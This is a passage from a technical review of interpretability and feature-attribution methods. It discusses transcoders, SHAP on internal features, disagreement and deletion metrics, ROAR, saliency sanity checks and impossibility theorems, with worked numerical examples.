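| Model | Same most likely token |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% |

Each figure comes from 150 prompts covering three tasks for an assistant with a memory: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding how to update stored facts, and answering questions from them. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, which limits what the model can write next. In the updating task, for example, the instructions allow only ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

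This makes agreement easier. If the original model gives one token a probability of 99%, the replacement can be quite inaccurate and still rank that token first, whereas a small error can reverse two leading tokens with probabilities of 45% and 40%. Anthropic's selection removed the first kind of prompt. The models and transcoders also differed, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap. But the type of transcoder is unlikely to explain it, because Mao and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, and in Anthropic's comparison that type agreed with the original model less often than cross-layer transcoders did.

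High agreement on narrow prompts is still useful for studying those prompts. Mao and colleagues used the features to identify which of the three tasks had gone wrong when the assistant gave a false answer. They were right in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the assistant's steps.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for two small open models. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Completeness here means the share of influence entering important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, not the property that attributions add up. For one prompt in Anthropic's study, the replacement score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. Neither score measures how often the replacement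 predicts the right token.

### The same output by a different mechanism

With its error terms, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose we replace the example network with its first hidden unit alone, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (2, 1) this gives 4 instead of 3, so an error term of −1 makes the match exact. If we then raise x1 to 3 and keep the error term fixed, the replacement gives 6 − 1 = 5, while the original gives 6 − 2 = 4. The replacement lacks the original's second hidden unit, which also responds to x1, but the outputs differ only once we change the input.

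A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs exactly and still get the mechanism wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i). The transcoders normally learned this same computation. He then repeated one point, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this point and produced the whole output for it. Training for sparsity encourages this shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of three.

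A simplified version of the feature, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), shows the problem. It adds its value to all three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it returns 1, so every output is correct. But its derivatives don't match the original layer's, because if x1 rises by 0.1, all three outputs rise by 0.1 instead of only the first. In this toy problem, Olah largely removed the false feature by adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original layer.

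Cross-layer transcoders can take shortcuts more easily because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes logical functions in a known series of steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs but replaced the series with several one-step calculations, and common sparsity penalties favoured this result. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in a language model given a question about Copenhagen and Denmark. With separate transcoders for each layer, features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this sequence. Its graph was easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but it may have left out steps that the model takes.

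The best evidence for a graph therefore comes from changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. This evidence supports a rough account of the main paths better than it supports the individual edges.

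### Are the original hidden units good enough?

All this effort is based on the assumption that the original hidden units are too hard to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, keeping only the strongly active units gave worse results than a transcoder on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski revisited this assumption by comparing individual transcoder features with individual hidden units, which they call neurons. In the models they studied, a unit's value can be positive or negative, and they treat each sign as a separate feature.

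In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were near copies of single hidden units. Their encoder and decoder weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as the unit's own. These copies are a minority of the features, but they are active much more often than the others. Two-thirds of the way through a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, they made up 9% of the features and 64% of all feature activity. In the early layers of that model, they were almost absent.

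The features that don't match a hidden unit are less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of this Gemma model, changing only the random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both runs | Of these, copies of a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
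| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder 30 times as wide only about doubled the number of repeatable features. Even the widest transcoder had hardly more repeatable features than the 20,480 features the layer already has, counting each sign of a hidden unit separately. A graph built from the non-repeatable features may depend on the transcoder's random seed, much as LIME's explanations depend on its random samples.

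These other features also describe the layer's sensitivity poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder's table of derivatives with the original layer's, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the tables are proportional. For the Gemma model, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the copies of hidden units alone. All the other features together scored about 0.05. Olah had warned that a good transcoder need not match the derivatives perfectly, since part of them may be a side effect of superposition, but a score of 0.05 is little evidence that these features share the layer's mechanism.

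They then built a replacement model directly from the hidden units, keeping only the most active ones for each token. Without further changes, this model did badly. After they added one trained linear map to each layer's output, its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, across several models. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on the prediction. Some of the replacement model's advantage may come from its training goal, because the linear maps were trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct each layer's output.

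Transcoders represented narrow concepts better than hidden units did. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best hidden unit almost never was. When a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red", the active hidden units all had several meanings. Some transcoder features combined two to four of these units and responded more specifically to red. Hidden units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret over their whole range of activity.

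The proportion of copies also depends on how the transcoder was trained. In transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, copies accounted for 13% to 25% of activity, compared with 64% in the same layer of the public transcoder, although they used a slightly stricter criterion for counting copies. With another training procedure, they found a substantial number of repeatable features that did not match single units, but did not explain what these features represent. They mainly studied separate transcoders for each layer, so the results for Anthropic's cross-layer type are preliminary.

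### Shapley values for internal features

We can also treat internal features as inputs and apply an ordinary attribution method to them, instead of tracing a graph. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,768 features from the model's seventh layer. They then trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes these features as input, to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and it was right 76% of the time. Finally, they used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

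To find out what the features did in the language model itself, they raised each one slightly and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the probe. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
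|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP values were weakly related to how much a feature mattered, and not detectably related to whether it pushed the model's output in a positive or negative direction. The probe's weights, which require no attribution method, were clearly better at indicating direction.

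Averaging probably explains the poor result for direction, at least for the linear probe. A feature's SHAP value in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences. Since those sentences and the background came from the same dataset, the average difference should be close to zero, and its sign should be largely due to chance. Averaging therefore discards the sign of the weight, which predicts the direction. When they scored each sentence separately and considered only its active features, the correlation with direction was positive but only 0.14.

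The test also applies SHAP to one model, the probe, and checks the result against another, GPT-2. The scores describe the probe, which can use a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it predicts the next word. A low correlation therefore shows the risk of using an explanation of the probe to explain the language model, not that SHAP misdescribed the probe. Agreement between methods didn't reveal this problem. When the probe was a neural network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none of the three predicted direction.

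Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, even though GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. They suggest that a deletion affects many features, but changes each too little to stand out.

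## How can an explanation be tested?

We usually have no correct answer against which to check an explanation of a network. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They compare methods with one another, change the input or the network and check whether the explanation fits the result, or build artificial tasks in which they know which inputs matter.

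### Disagreement between methods

Earlier sections explained the example network's output f(2, 1) = 3 in several ways.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 3 | Change in output per small change in the input |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | Estimated fall in output if the input becomes zero |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | Actual fall in output if the input becomes zero |
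| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 7/3 | Share of the output along a straight line from (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | Share of the output, averaged over the orders of adding inputs |

Most of these differences are not errors. The sensitivities and the Shapley values are both correct, although x2 is three times as important as x1 in one set and equally important in the other. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

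But when two calculations are meant to produce the same quantity and their results differ, at least one result is wrong. Gradient times input estimates what leave-one-out measures, so its 2 for x1 is wrong by 1. Integrated Gradients with 10 points gave x1 a share of 0.8 instead of 2/3, and two runs of LIME with the same settings can select different inputs.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ. They considered it a disagreement when two methods gave different top inputs, ranked the inputs in a different order or gave an input opposite signs.

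Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. One test used a network that predicts from seven inputs whether COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, rates a person as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, so the two methods tended to put the inputs in opposite orders for those defendants. Random sampling can't explain much of this disagreement, because they computed exact Shapley values and gave the other methods enough samples for their results to settle.

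The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the second estimates each input's share of the output. This suggests that many of the disagreements arose because the methods measure different quantities.

The results for photographs varied even more. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored a small number of image regions, ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so their exact order may mean little. For a news-topic classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

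Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) includes such agreement in a network's training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. The methods may agree for a good reason if this training makes the network more nearly linear, but their agreement alone doesn't show that it has. In the GPT-2 experiment in the previous section, three methods gave broadly similar rankings, but none predicted the direction of a feature's effect.

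### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests a ranking of the inputs by showing how the output changes as they are removed, from most to least important. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve shows how the output changes as the inputs are restored in the same order, starting from an empty or blurred input, so a large area is better. For image classifiers, researchers often subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

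Both curves depend on what replaces the missing inputs. The table gives the example network's output at (2, 1) after the first removal. The output after the second removal is the same in either order.

| Replacement value | Output if x1 goes first | Output if x2 goes first | Better ranking by the deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | x2, then x1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | x1, then x2 |

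The network and the output being explained are the same in every row, but which ranking is better changes from row to row. In large networks, replacing parts of the input may also make it off-distribution, and the output may then fall for that reason rather than because the input has lost information.

Deletion scores raise another problem when methods differ in how much they remove. Researchers testing language models sometimes treat each word's score as a probability. They keep the word with that probability and otherwise replace its embedding with zeros. They then compute

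sufficiency = (D0 − D) / D0

where D is the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those for the altered text, and D0 is the distance when every word is blank. (A negative result counts as zero.) If the important words have high scores, they usually survive, and the prediction should hardly change.

But a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026) showed this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and film reviews.

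| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing (removes one token's content at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers contain no information about the model, but they beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the others. To correct for differences in how many words are kept, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen value. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the average share of words kept from 0.5 to 0.34 without changing their order. They compare the methods at 19 levels, from 5% to 95% of words kept, and calculate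 the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, random scores came last in sufficiency for both language models tested, averaged over five datasets. On a companion score, which measures how far the prediction moves when the words rated important are removed, random scores still beat two of the eight methods on one model and three on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on this score for both models, but for one its lead was only 0.520 to 0.517. The methods' advantage over random scores also appeared mainly when more than half of the words remained, so the test provides little evidence that they can identify a few decisive words.

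### Optimising the score directly

If a method's goal is a high insertion and deletion score, it can be trained to achieve one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce importance maps for an image classifier, which itself stays unchanged:

1. The second network gives every pixel a score.
2. The software picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise.
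3. Training adjusts the second network so that the classifier assigns a high probability to its original label.

Because k varies at random, this approximately maximises the area under the whole insertion curve. Møller and colleagues trained the method on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. The method's average score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, was 0.494. The next best method scored 0.455, although that average covers only three of the classifiers. Integrated Gradients scored 0.374 and plain gradients 0.294.

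Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four classifiers. On the other, VGG16, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image. Even direct optimisation therefore doesn't always find the best available ranking. One reason may be that Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass, while RISE tests the classifier many times on each photograph.

The scores also depended on the replacement. For one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blurring, while RISE scored 0.27 and 0.20. Ra-NEM ranked first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third whether the replacement was zeros, blurring or noise, but Ra-NEM had been trained with all three replacements.

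Ra-NEM is a sensible way to look for faithful maps if faithfulness means a good insertion and deletion score. The score is less useful as evidence of anything else, such as which pixels the classifier relied on in the intact photograph, because training may find pixels that strongly affect the output only when most of the image is missing. When a method is optimised for a score, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so support for the explanation has to come from a different kind of test.

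In another test, Møller and colleagues measured what share of the pixels they had to replace with zeros to change one classifier's label. It took 17% when they chose the pixels using Ra-NEM and 24% using RISE. This is still a deletion test, so it adds little independent evidence. They also checked that the maps change when the classifier's weights do, a test described below.

A single ranking of inputs cannot always give the best set at every size. Suppose A is the best single input, with an output of 0.6, while B and C together give 1 and every other pair gives at most 0.6. A ranking that puts A first cannot have B and C as its top two, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real models probably often violate the assumption that the best small set is always part of the best larger one.

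### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They compute an importance map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks are trained on images with pixels replaced in this way, a fall in their accuracy should reflect lost information, and a larger fall means a better map.

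When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, which is why retraining is needed.

They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

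On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. (Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the input.) Two methods related to SmoothGrad did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

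The gradients may still be right, because they describe the original network, whereas retraining shows how well a new network can do without the removed pixels. The new network's accuracy may not fall if other pixels carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different fractions of the inputs to detect such redundancy. This takes a lot of computation. Their experiments used 540 altered datasets, with five training runs for each.

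Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious problem with ROAR scores, which can improve even when an importance map gains no information about the network. Blurring a finished map uses only the map itself, so it can't add such information, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value in a map with the largest value nearby improved the score in 74. Under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, the two changes improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

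This is probably because blurred maps remove compact regions instead of scattered pixels, and a network can often reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours. Song and colleagues compared removing random pixels with removing a random rectangle from photographs of birds.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
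| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle would look like an excellent explanation compared with random pixels, although neither depends on the network. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also construct an example without images in which ROAR scores explanations wrongly. Suppose the label always equals x1, and x2 is unrelated to it. If a bad network relies on x2, an explanation that correctly highlights x2 gets a poor score, because a new network can still predict the label from x1. An explanation that always highlights x1, whatever the network, gets a perfect score. ROAR is therefore a more direct test of whether the highlighted inputs are informative about the label than of whether the original network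 used them.

### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses its training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to design two tests. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

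The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM uses derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any network.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With a black baseline, both methods give a black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background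 stays visible in the map of any network.

Passing the test is weak evidence for an explanation. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because it would produce a completely different map for each network. The test can detect when a map doesn't depend on the training, but not whether a dependence is of the right kind. Ra-NEM's maps had a correlation of only 0.05 with those for a randomised classifier. This rules out that the method merely outlines objects, but doesn't confirm that it selects the right pixels.

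Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the data. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps can look alike even if the method is not faulty. The paper used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object in each case, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks.

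The tests also give conflicting results about which methods are good. Plain gradients passed the randomisation tests but did no better than random in ROAR. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares tests of explanations on tabular data and observes that having so many tests to choose from leaves users unsure how to proceed.

### Data with a known answer

A more direct approach is to build the data so that the relevant inputs are known, as in the two-object pictures. The network still has to learn the intended rule. If it predicts the label another way, a correct explanation of the network will disagree with the expected answer.

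Clark, Oliveira and colleagues used a controlled task of this kind in *Feature salience* (2026) to ask whether importance scores follow information about the label or simply what stands out in a picture. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs and added a translucent watermark in three ways:

- In the informative version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the uninformative version, half of each had it.
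- In the plain version, no photograph had it during training.

They trained 25 networks on each version, using five divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights. The networks trained on the informative version used the watermark as a clue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these networks scored 0.92 at distinguishing cats from dogs when the watermark was informative and 0.79 when it wasn't. The networks trained on the uninformative version scored 0.89 in both cases.

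The researchers then used five methods to explain the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever version the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained for the networks trained on the informative and uninformative versions.

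| Method | Watermark present or absent | Informative or uninformative training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 70% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 67% | 3% |

With the plain version included, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67%. The watermark's importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. A user who saw the watermark highlighted therefore could not tell whether the network had learned to use it as evidence of a dog.

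Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect salience, meaning features such as brightness and sharp edges. They also stored the same photographs with the colour scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training versions. The other two methods still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

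Part of this reversal probably comes from the baseline. A baseline of zero would represent black on the original scale and white on the reversed one, so the two explanations would compare the photograph with different images. The ε-rule also depends on what zero represents, because in a ReLU network it is close to gradient times input.

The experiment is stronger evidence against using attributions to find inputs that are informative about the label than against attributions in general, because an input can affect a network's output without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on plain photographs but 0.85 on the set where most dogs and few cats had a watermark. The watermark evidently affected their output, so a faithful explanation should assign it some importance. A network trained on the uninformative version may also use the watermarked pixels to cancel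 out the watermark's effect on the rest of the picture. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, which might have distinguished some of these cases. They also tested only one type of convolutional network, with the methods' default settings.

Their result also suggests that tests with known answers can mislead. If researchers insert bright artificial lesions into medical scans, a method that mostly detects contrast will find them and seem to explain the network. Clark and colleagues recommend matching the inserted features to their surroundings in brightness and contrast.

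### Tests with people

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do or find its faults. A good experiment would give some participants the explanation and others only the model's predictions, then ask both groups how the model will respond to new cases. Asking participants whether the explanation looks right would instead measure its plausibility.

The user study by Krishna and colleagues shows how unreliable such judgments can be. They showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition.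 Intuition is a poor way to judge an explanation, especially since people can deliberately make a model's explanations misleading, as Sarpong and Commey note.

Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to choose a method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. The study didn't test whether any of the explanations improved the participants' understanding of the network.

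Krishna and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments that came closer to testing this. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists misunderstood common explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had earlier found that a supposedly interpretable model could make people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. Seeing how a model works may therefore give people unwarranted confidence in it.

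The experiment with wolves and huskies was more encouraging, since LIME's explanations led most of the students to notice that the classifier was detecting snow. But the researchers had planted a single fault that was easy to recognise once highlighted. They also questioned the same students before and after showing the explanations, without a comparison group that only had more time to look at the photographs. The watermark experiment suggests that LIME might also have highlighted a conspicuous patch of snow for a classifier that had not learned to use it, and the students would then have rejected a sound model.

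## What can these explanations not establish, even when computed correctly?

Even an exact attribution may not show how the network would respond to a different input. A rejected loan applicant who learns that her income lowered her score may conclude that a higher income would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some of the most popular methods, such a conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess.

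### A theorem about complete attributions

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. (Complete attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.)

"Linear" is a condition on how the method treats models without interactions. If f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), each input must get the attribution that its own function would get alone. By completeness, this is

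a_i = f_i(x_i) − (average of f_i over the baseline)

The condition doesn't require the network to be linear. It also differs from the weighted-sum property in Sundararajan and colleagues' list, which would be too weak here. For example, a method could attribute to x1 the output's derivative with respect to x1, and attribute the rest of the total to x2. This method is complete and has the weighted-sum property, yet it gives the exact slope for x1.

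Suppose we want to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases within some neighbourhood of its current value. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with freely chosen behaviour outside it. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and ReLU networks can compute those.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, so what the model does there affects the attribution.

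Now take any rule that reads the attributions and announces "rises" or "falls". Its sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is its lowest probability of announcing "rises" for any model whose output does rise. Its specificity is its lowest probability of announcing "falls" for any model whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing "rises" at random 70% of the time, without using the attributions, gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These add up to 1, which is already the limit, so no way of using the attributions can beat random guessing in the worst case.

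We can see why in networks that have only one input, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the output at the baseline. The table shows three small networks of this kind at x = 2, with a baseline of 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

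Given an attribution of 2, a rule outputs "rises" with the same probability p whichever network produced the attribution. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

If f has only one input and the baseline is a population, that input's SHAP value is f(x) minus the population average of f. Changing the network far from x can give that average, and therefore the SHAP value, almost any value without affecting the slope at x. The argument extends to more inputs through sums of one-input functions, where the linearity condition makes each input's attribution depend only on its own function.

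The sign of an attribution can be wrong about whether raising an input raises the output, even for very smooth functions. Suppose f(x) = x², and the inputs and the baseline are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average output is 1/3. At x = 0.5 the attribution is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08, although raising x raises the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for half of the inputs.

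### Does the theorem matter for trained networks?

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, which training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. In some tests, gradients and LIME did better than the complete and linear methods. In others, no method did better than guessing. The problem therefore occurs in trained networks as well as in specially constructed functions, but such experiments can't establish how common it is. The theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME, so it can't explain why they sometimes failed.

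Knowing more about the model can make an attribution informative again. If we know that the output never falls as x rises, we can rule out the last network in the table. We still can't tell the other two apart, so we don't know whether raising x further would increase the output.

Averaging over many cases doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, examine the common practice of dropping inputs whose average absolute SHAP value is small. This can discard an input the model depends on. Suppose the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the model is 2x1 + x2 − 2x1x2. With marginal removal, the SHAP value of x2 is exactly 0 at both points, but changing x2 from 1 to 0 at (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 2. The effects of x2 cancel because marginal removal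 also evaluates the model at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The SHAP value of x2 is nonzero at those two points, so including them in the average would reveal the dependence.

Some writers accept such criticisms but still recommend the methods. The Mindful Modeler blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target has a perfect definition, and treats the criticisms mostly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory work with a method like permutation importance. It is less convincing against Bilodeau and colleagues, whose question is precisely defined. There is also a better way to answer a question like theirs than with an imperfect attribution.

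### Asking the network directly

That alternative is to state the question and run the network on inputs chosen to answer it. If the loan applicant wants to know whether an income a third higher would get her accepted, running the model once with that income and her other details unchanged gives the exact answer, so she doesn't need an attribution.

Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose she can change one input by up to 1 in either direction and wants to know whether any value in that range would bring acceptance. If acceptable values fill a fraction q of the range, then n random queries all miss them with probability (1 − q)^n. To find one with probability P, we need

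n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

A limit on the slope of the output gives a value for q. If the slope never exceeds 5 and the output at the best input value in the range exceeds the acceptance threshold by 2, then every input value within 2/5 = 0.4 of the best one is also acceptable. These values cover a length of 0.8 in a range of length 2, so q = 0.8/2 = 0.4. For P = 0.9, the formula gives 4.5, so five queries are enough.

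This assumes that the best value is not close to the edge of the range. If it lies exactly at the edge, only half the acceptable stretch is inside the range, q falls to 0.2, and 11 queries are needed. With a single input, evenly spaced queries are better than random ones. Querying changes of −0.8, 0 and 0.8 would always find an acceptable value in either case.

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of inputs that can change together. Suppose there are ten such inputs, and the acceptable values fill 40% of each one's range. Then q is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, and a 90% chance of success takes about 22,000 queries. That many queries is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. If the best point is in a corner of the ten-dimensional region, the number rises to about 22 million.

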